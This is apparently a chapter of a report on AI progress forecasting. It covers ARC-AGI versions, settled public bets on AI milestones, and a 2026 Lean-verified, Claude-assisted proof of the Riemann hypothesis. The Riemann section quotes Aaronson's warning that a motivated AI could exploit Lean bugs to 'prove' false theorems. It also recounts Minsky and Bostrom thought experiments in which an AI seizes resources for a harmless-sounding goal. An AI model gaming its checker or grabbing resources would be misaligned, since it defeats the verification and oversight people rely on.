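The dates mostly support ARC Prize. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, three years before o3. A preview of ARC-AGI-3 came out in July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) confirmed the plan to release the full version at a time when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored only 24 percent. So the organizers were working on each new version before AI had beaten the previous one. *ARC-AGI-3* also openly describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" and new versions as a necessary consequence.

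Chollet's account of what a pass would mean has changed more than the tests have. In 2019 he presented ARC as a way to compare the general intelligence of machines and people fairly. In January 2025, just after o3's result, he called it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. By that account, a pass showed that a system had some of this ability, while giving little indication of how much. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who had read only the first would have expected a pass to show more. The second looks partly like a retreat because it came after the score.

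Chollet handled ARC-AGI-3 better. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, when the best models still scored below 1 percent, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Scores improved rapidly within six months, and ARC Prize acknowledged this as real progress. But the same report said the test would "warn" of AGI's arrival, a much stronger claim than ARC Prize was willing to defend in September.

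Chollet's revised timeline is further evidence that he responds to results. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems while answering. This is a substantial revision, since his organization had announced fourteen months earlier that progress towards AGI had stalled. It is also consistent with his older view that pre-training alone would not be enough, so he was not conceding the argument about scaling.

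Low scores at launch also call for some caution, because a new version starts near zero partly as a result of the designers looking for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". How fast the score then rises is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before an AI system passed 85 percent. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months before a model came within half a point of that mark, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months if one accepts the Provider Adapter score. Some of the acceleration is due to AI companies paying more attention to ARC. All four major American ones were reporting ARC results by the end of 2025.

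### When nobody can write another test

Chollet's standing criterion for AGI does not depend on any one version of ARC. He said that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible", as quoted in TechTwisted's *Leading AI Researcher Launches Foundation to Set New Standards for AGI Testing*.

The criterion guards against a system that has merely trained for one benchmark. A single suitable task is enough to show that it has not yet been met. Showing that it has been met is much harder, because failing to think of such a task does not prove that none exists. The search for one has no deadline, and the people who make the tests would also have to declare it hopeless.

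"Easy for regular humans" also needs a definition. If only two in ten people need to succeed, a task can count as easy even though most people fail it. Requiring eight in ten to succeed within a few minutes would exclude many tasks, so AGI would arrive sooner by this criterion. Including physical tasks would delay it. Most adults can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, so AI could not meet the criterion until robots could do the same, however well a model does on a screen.

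Chollet could make the criterion resolvable by specifying in advance how to search for tasks. For example, an independent team might get a year and a set budget to produce 50 new on-screen tasks that at least eight in ten people solve within ten minutes and the best available model usually fails. If two such teams in a row failed to produce them, the criterion would count as met. His five-year estimate gives a date, around 2030, but he has not tied it to a procedure of this kind.

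The next version of ARC may show whether ARC Prize will keep to tasks that are easy for "regular humans". After Astra, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger name open-ended innovation as the theme of ARC-AGI-4, but had found no official release material for it. Few ordinary people would find it easy to invent something important or improve an AI system. If the new tasks require that, a model's failure on them might not show that anyone can still write the kind of test Chollet described.

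## Public bets on AI capabilities that have been settled

ARC Prize writes its own tests and decides what counts as passing, whereas both sides of a bet have to agree to the terms first. Several people have lost public bets on AI. The earliest well-known case came 25 years before GPT-3.

### Two dinners at Bell Labs

In March 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, researchers at Bell Labs, bet each other two dinners on the future of neural networks. Jackel headed the group working on adaptive systems. Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines, a rival method with a much better mathematical theory. LeCun, then a colleague, signed as witness. Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* describes the terms.

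- Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, with clear conditions and bounds, why large neural networks trained on large datasets worked well. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would still win if he was the one who worked it out.
- Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of this kind, trained by backpropagation (the algorithm that adjusts each layer by passing the error backwards through the network). Jackel took the other side.

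Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005. Vapnik lost mainly because he had bet that "nobody" would be using them. According to Hinton, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, but companies still used it to detect credit card fraud. If Vapnik had bet on what most researchers would be doing, he might well have won.

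Hinton thinks both men misread the obstacle, which was practical rather than theoretical. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, states that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. This argument from scale has held up well, but neither bet had a condition about computers or data.

### Caplan's economics exams

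In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labor economics. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan suspected that enthusiasts had been showing him only the best outputs.

Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research organization Epoch AI, thought a D was remarkable. As Barnett argued in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, ten years earlier a language model could rarely produce a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He offered Caplan a bet, although Caplan had won all 24 of his previous ones. Caplan (2023) published the terms in *AI Bet!*

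1. By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each.
2. Caplan grades the answers on the same scale as his students'. Barnett wins if at least five of the six get an A or A-minus.
3. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. If more than four exams drop out, the bet is off.
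4. The loser owes the winner $500. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

With equal stakes, a bettor normally needs a 50 percent chance of winning to break even, but Barnett needs a higher chance because he paid in advance. At 4 percent interest, his $500 would grow to about $633 in six years. If Caplan would return that stake and pay another $500 on losing, Barnett needs a 63 percent chance of winning to break even. Caplan himself paid in advance in 2017, when he bet the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 2030.

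Caplan relied on base rates, estimating that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. A reader replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95 percent of the time but miss every technology that matters until it is obvious. The rule also fits the bet badly, because a technology can fall far short of its promoters' promises and still pass an economics exam. The relevant base rate was how quickly language models had been improving on exams.

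OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Barnett ran it on the same exam within days, tried to grade as strictly as Caplan, and gave it 66 points, above the 60 needed for an A. Caplan himself graded a second run by a reader, Collin Gray, and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

GPT-4 still made elementary mistakes. One question described a government that starts licensing car mechanics without improving their work, and asked whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer was yes, because licensing reduces supply and nothing reduces demand. GPT-4 said no in both runs and got 2 points out of 10 from Barnett and 3 from Caplan. (One of Barnett's readers took GPT-4's side, since a license that is easy to get might not reduce supply at all.)

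In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me," but did not concede the bet because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how far Caplan moved. If each exam in 2029 had been a coin toss between an A and a B, Barnett would have had a 7 in 64 chance, or 11 percent, of getting at least five As. After a single exam, Caplan put Barnett's chance at 85 to 90 percent, which multiplies the odds by somewhere between 45 and 75.

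Caplan had good reason to hesitate because he had discussed the exam on his blog, so the answers might have been in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him they weren't, but he checked by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a course he had never taught before. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. "This is the real deal," he wrote, and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

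Caplan's grading shows why the right of appeal mattered. He took five of 15 points off GPT-4's answer to a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that an experiment would be useful for convincing supporters that the policy is misguided. Some readers complained that he was marking the model down for its politics. GPT-4 got an A anyway, so Barnett didn't need to appeal. If the result had been closer, the dispute would have gone to Tabarrok, who had been enthusiastic about ChatGPT from the start.

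Caplan's winning streak had not formally ended when the Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) reported its end that April. In January 2025 Metaculus, a forecasting site, still had an open question on when he would first announce that he had lost a bet. A month later a prediction market gave him a 7 percent chance of winning this one. So he had apparently neither paid nor conceded nearly two years after GPT-4's first A, and he didn't have to do either before 2029. He accepted the evidence almost at once, which matters more for the argument about AI than when he pays.

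### Seven milestones, two of them enough

Barnett made another bet that same week, which he later lost. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong had put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 percent, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher on AI trends, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a set deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favor for 1 January 2030.

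Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version, so he needed a 75 percent chance of winning to break even, while they needed 25 percent. Barnett said at the time that he thought he was more than 50 percent likely to lose the 2030 bet, which was consistent with taking it at those odds.

The odds also did not match the claim Barnett was answering. As one commenter pointed out, someone could give dangerous AI a 30 percent chance by 2029 without giving anything a 75 percent chance by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer in short timelines should think them much more likely than AGI itself. That reply is fair for the exam and programming benchmarks but weaker for the dishwashing robot and the self-driving car, since a program could be dangerous without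 being able to wash dishes or drive. However, the other side needed only two of the seven milestones to win.

| Milestone | End of 2023 | 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | Not shown; average above 80% | Not shown for every task |
| A training run that uses more than 10^30 operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | No | Unclear; the largest runs came near $1 billion |
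| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | No | Yes, from September 2024 |
| More than 80% of competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, solved at the first attempt | No | No qualifying result known |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | No | Yes, July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | No | No |
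| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No | No |

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both men paid, although no milestone had clearly been reached when either conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80 percent in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he would very probably lose, and because any win would probably come down to a technicality.

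They lost the bet, as they had predicted. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 95 percent on a sample of MATH problems in September 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result other people had also bet on. These results met two of the bet's conditions more than five months before the deadline.

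A model may never clearly pass every subject in MMLU. Gema and colleagues checked a sample of its questions in 2024 and found errors in more than half of those on virology. A model that answers the virology questions correctly will be marked wrong on many of them, so the requirement to pass every subject partly tests whether a model reproduces errors in the answer key.

#### What Barnett had misjudged

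In his retrospective, Barnett said the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time, and that he was surprised so few people had accepted it.

Barnett's worst mistake was about the MATH benchmark. He had relied on descriptions of it as a difficult set of competition problems, on which the best published score was only 6.9 percent. In mid-2022 Google's model Minerva scored about 50 percent. Barnett then downloaded the problems and estimated that 80 percent of them only required putting numbers into a known method. He also noticed that the 6.9 percent came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. The score had been low largely because nobody had tried a good model.

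He found similar problems with other milestones. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU. A program could pass all the tests in APPS and still be wrong. The compute used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would have increased it 128-fold and pushed the cost past the threshold. He had meant the Tesla milestone to represent human-level driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

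Barnett apparently also wrote a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, saying that his timelines had been too long and that extrapolating past trends would have shown he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

The structure of the bet made this worse. If each of the seven milestones had an independent 20 percent chance of happening by the deadline, the chance that at most one would happen was 58 percent. At 25 percent each, it was 45 percent. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore needed nearly every milestone to be quite unlikely, and a few careless choices were enough to turn a good bet into a bad one. The milestones were not independent, since a better model tends to do better on several benchmarks at once, and this probably helped them a little.

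One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett refused, and distinguished two meanings of AGI. His median date for a system that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He put the second date later because regulation, war or other obstacles could long delay the effects of impressive software. He said he had always seen a large gap between benchmark performance and economic effects, and had chosen benchmarks for the bet because people who expected either a sudden or a slow takeoff could accept them.

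His position is coherent, and he had stated it before he lost. It also means he could never have learned much from the bet about the kind of AGI he cared about. Winning would have been good evidence against very short timelines, but losing mostly showed that he had chosen easy benchmarks.

### Five pictures for $100

The third case began in May 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and found that it mixed up the parts of his descriptions. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix this. A commenter, Vitor, replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building general intelligence.

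They bet $100 each, at even odds, on what the best image generator would be able to do on 1 June 2025. Alexander published the terms in *My Bet*, the same post in which he retried Marcus's old prompts. There were five scenes, each in a given style:

1. in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth;
2. in oils, a man in a factory who looks at a cat in a top hat;
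3. as digital art, a child who rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
4. as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox wearing lipstick;
5. in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral who holds a red basketball.

The prompts are difficult because the model must get the relations between the objects right. A model that only includes the right objects may put the lipstick on the astronaut or the key in the woman's hand. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would decide any dispute.

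Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the bet easier to win than it sounds. A model that gets one image in ten right has a 65 percent chance of at least one success per prompt, and about a 77 percent chance of winning the bet. At one image in five, it is practically certain to win. The condition therefore tests whether a model can sometimes combine objects correctly, and Vitor could have demanded a much stricter one for the same stake.

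In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet after three months. Someone with access to Google's unreleased model Imagen had run the prompts for him, with robots in place of the people, and he counted three of the five as correct. Many readers disagreed. The data-labelling company Surge AI asked its own raters, who decided that Imagen had not met the terms. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

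His mistake shows that "correct in every detail" was less precise than it looked. Two people can agree that a picture should show a bell on a llama's tail and still disagree about whether a vague golden blob near the tail is a bell. The agreed terms also didn't allow him to swap the people for robots, and he had no need to hurry, since most of the three years remained. The dispute ended once the models were good enough. In March 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new image generator, which got all five scenes right, and in July Alexander announced that Gwern agreed he had won.

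If Vitor were right that combining objects correctly is as hard as general intelligence, GPT-4o would have to be generally intelligent, which hardly anyone believes. More likely, the problem was easier than he thought. He could still answer that five scenes with two or three relations each do not amount to "truly solving" it, and that the old mistakes might return in a scene with ten relations, a case the bet's terms don't cover.

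Alexander's claim also went further than the bet. The full title of his post was *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, but the winning system, GPT-4o's image generator, differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a picture. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's generator as autoregressive and built into the language model, and has not said how large it is. Google's 2022 paper on Imagen provides better evidence for Alexander's explanation. It compared versions of the model and found that enlarging the part that processes the text improved the match between prompt and picture more than enlarging the part that generates the image. This tested size directly, but only on one model and within a limited range.

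### Who loses first

Caplan, Barnett, Besiroglu and Vitor all bet that AI would not reach a milestone by a certain date, and all underestimated how fast it would improve on the agreed measure. But a list of early results will always make this side look worse than it is, because people who bet against a milestone can lose at any time before the deadline but can win only once it passes.

Suppose people make a hundred five-year bets on whether AI will do various things, and AI does half of them in time, at a steady rate. After two years, 20 bets have been settled and the skeptics have lost all of them, although their final record will be 50 to 50, because skeptics can win only at the deadline. Had Barnett and Besiroglu bet only on the dishwashing robot and the Tesla milestone, for example, they would have won on 1 January 2026, and far fewer people would have heard of the bet.

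Still, the speed of some losses is hard to dismiss. Caplan gave AI six years to do something it did in about two months. The nearer of Barnett and Besiroglu's deadlines was almost four years away when they made their bet, but Barnett conceded after about 11 months and Besiroglu after about 20.

None of these bets required AGI, and none required that scale produce the result. Caplan's exams are the closest to evidence for scaling. GPT-4 appeared within months of ChatGPT, outside estimates put its training compute at several times that of its predecessor, and it answered without the long written reasoning of later models. But OpenAI did not disclose its size or training methods, so better data or fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement. o1 reached the MATH milestone, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning and test-time compute count as scaling applies to that bet too.

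When Caplan announced the bet, a reader of his blog raised a different objection, that passing exams has little economic value except to students who want to cheat, so a grade might not mean much either way. Caplan and Barnett have since made a second bet, which Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by 2043, world output in any single year exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. This bet is much closer to what the two men disagree about, but it may take 20 years to settle.

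## Mathematical milestones named in advance

The olympiad gold medal that met one of Barnett and Besiroglu's conditions was also the subject of an older bet between the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mathematics suits bets because people seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, though they can still disagree about what to conclude about the machine that helped find it.

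### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In November 2021, while arguing about how AI would develop, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a concrete prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent. Christiano (2022) restated the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits.

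Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He specified in advance that this would normally be problem 6, but that problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

The stake was "epistemic credit", which follows from the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts.

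| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | about 1/8 bit |

If a reader had trusted both men equally, a gold medal would raise Yudkowsky's share of that trust from 50 to about 67 percent. Without one, Christiano's share would rise only from 50 to 52 percent. Christiano added that readers could reasonably shift their trust less than this, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully.

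The ratio also compares only these two forecasts, and both men thought a gold medal unlikely. One commenter on Christiano's post did better by giving it 30 percent, nearly double Yudkowsky's 16, which was double Christiano's 8. An early price on the prediction market Manifold was 58 percent.

Christiano wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI abilities, from 30 to about 50 percent. These changes would multiply the odds by about 2 and 2.3. He would not change either estimate if an AI won only a silver or bronze medal. In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky listed no inferences of his own. He stressed that they had settled on the olympiad only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his, such as the world economy doubling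 within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano answered that he would be happy to bet on fast growth too.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the speed of progress. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, so that a well-informed person could rule out some surprises, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict. Christiano believed they were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so neither outcome of the bet could favour one method over another. He also wrote that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort limits AI more than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling" does. Anyone who cites the medal as a win for scaling is therefore drawing a conclusion that the bet did not test and that Christiano had partly rejected in advance.

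### Silver, then gold

The rule about the hardest problem mattered in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But under the rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, and people translated the questions into formal language for them.

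In July 2025 two language models reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Three former IMO medallists had graded each answer independently and agreed on the marks. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think, graded by the contest's own coordinators. Both models worked within the official time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both failed problem 6.

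A commenter on Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the standards of the bet, but the Manifold market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. His forecast on gold was wrong. His other forecast was right, because problem 6 counted as the hardest in 2025 and no AI had solved it under the agreed conditions. He had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as a solution to that problem, but less.

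A bet between a forum user named Kelvin and Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute, was more closely linked to scaling. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes the terms, which followed a Metaculus question except that the AI did not have to be open-source. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. The post doesn't give Vassar's stake, so readers can't calculate the break-even probability.

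Vassar asked Kelvin how he would change his views if AI didn't come close. Kelvin answered that he would think superintelligence was further away and that progress was probably "bottlenecked on search algorithms, rather than compute power/model-size". He would therefore have counted a loss as evidence against scaling, but he did not say that a win would be evidence for it. Kelvin appears to have won the bet on the July 2025 results, although neither man seems to have announced a settlement.

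A commenter on his post expected AI to solve mathematics soon, but with systems that would be incompetent at most real-world tasks, like a program that plays Go. That describes the specialized systems of 2024 quite well, but not those of 2025, which were language models. OpenAI credited its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Whether the medal counts as a success for scaling depends on how scaling is defined, as with o3's score on ARC.

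### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that a certain function, now called the Riemann zeta function, has all its "non-trivial" zeros on one line. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives a simpler version about prime numbers in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the number expected on this assumption by at most roughly √n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √n is 1,000.

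On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he withheld the readable version because Claude's attempt ran to 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

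Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the famous one. The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, therefore checked four things, which they set out in a joint statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

1. The hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib, where experts had already vetted the wording.
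2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained identical copies of the proof.
3. Two independent programs found that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

On 21 November they declared "full confidence" in the proof, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. The same code proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions.

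Aaronson had warned a day earlier that bugs in Lean had previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs. He still bet that the proof would stand, since no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction. The joint statement also reduces the worry, because two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

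unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a bet on its prize could not resolve before late 2028. A bet on "a proof that Lean accepts" would have resolved within about a day.

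### Was this the warning sign that people had named?

Yudkowsky responded that over the last three decades, no other mathematical result had been so clearly "named, in advance" as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post, in which he does not identify anyone who had named the result.

The Riemann hypothesis has long appeared in writing about AI risk. A widely used AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, with suggesting that a program built to solve it might take over the Earth's resources to make more computers. Yudkowsky told a similar story in 2001. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) cites another version from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing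 hardware for the same purpose.

These stories warn that a harmless-sounding task, such as resolving the hypothesis, could lead a machine already powerful enough to seize a planet to do so. Bostrom made the same point with an AI that makes paperclips. None of the three stories implies that a proof would be a sign of danger, so they don't support Yudkowsky's claim, but they do explain why the result alarmed people who knew the stories.

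His argument about selection is stronger. An AI company can try its models on a thousand open problems and announce only the ones they solve. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the models will solve about ten, and these will tend to be problems that happen to suit machines. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October gave people reason to suspect this kind of selection. Mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone could know whether it suited machines, so selection is a weaker explanation for an AI solving it.

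Few forecasters expected it so soon.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Metaculus | Just before the announcement | A proof in 2035 |
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | October 2026 | Perhaps an AI-assisted proof by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | Before the announcement | 10% that any further Millennium problem, of which this was one, would fall by the end of 2026 |

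Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. They also had a recent reason to revise it, because on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from Riemann's line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even this partial result in his lifetime, and that he found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

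A commenter on Aaronson's blog said he had bet a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written over almost 12 years without AI. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission, but his former adviser Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, considers it credible and sees no major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If the proof is correct, one very persistent person was able to solve the problem, so Claude's part in solving it would be weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

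### How much did Alpöge steer?

Alpöge's note gives the fullest account of who did what. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. The argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because defining one would require something like a way to differentiate them. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two recent approaches that worked in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers.

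From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes of length X, Claude proposed that the chain have length √X. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians. He counts tens of such contributions. His timeline starts with OpenAI's result of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

By this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work. But he works for the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in the claim. He also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his warning that his description of those parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He has not published his prompts, the amount of computation,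 or the version of Claude he used.

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have achieved it alone. He pointed to months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and reasoned that AGI would not have needed any. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

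Some evidence supports Marcus's view. In August Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude did not resolve it but produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

The comparison is suggestive, but Alpöge's guidance may not be the only thing that changed between August and November. He may have used a better model or far more computation, and he had OpenAI's October theorem to build on. Anthropic could test Marcus's claim by giving the same model only what was public on 6 October and letting it run without an expert. It could also give the model to other number theorists to see how much the result depends on who guides it. The claim that the model "could not have done it on its own" is a reasonable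 guess, but nobody has tested it this way.

### Checkers and scale

Marcus also argues that the proof depended on tools that exist only for mathematics. He describes Lean as a symbolic AI system and Mathlib as the product of years of work by hundreds if not thousands of people. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

The comparison with Deep Blue seems unfair to Claude, because Deep Blue was built for chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about tax. Lean also did less than Marcus suggests. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core of the program applies logical rules to confirm that an argument has no gaps. Lean would have rejected a bad proof, but it could not have suggested chains of theta lifts.

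Still, a reliable checker makes a big difference to a long proof. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being sound. With Lean, Alpöge and Claude could find each faulty step and replace it. The proof is therefore a counterexample to LeCun's premise that an autoregressive model never recovers from its mistakes, at least where software can detect them. Turning human proofs into checkable code is also one of the tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage, so Marcus had not always treated it as a minor skill.

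The result is much less clear for the scaling hypothesis. A proponent can say that a general language model helped to solve a problem whose solution was not in its training data, six years after GPT-3 struggled to add five-digit numbers. That counts against the view that such models only retrieve and interpolate. But larger models, reinforcement learning, heavy test-time compute, Lean and Alpöge could each have been essential, and outsiders cannot tell which were while the model and its training remain undisclosed. Lean would also be useful in training, since it can grade a model's attempts without human help. A skeptic who expected AI to advance quickly wherever answers are easy to check would have found the proof less surprising than one who expected language models to stall everywhere.

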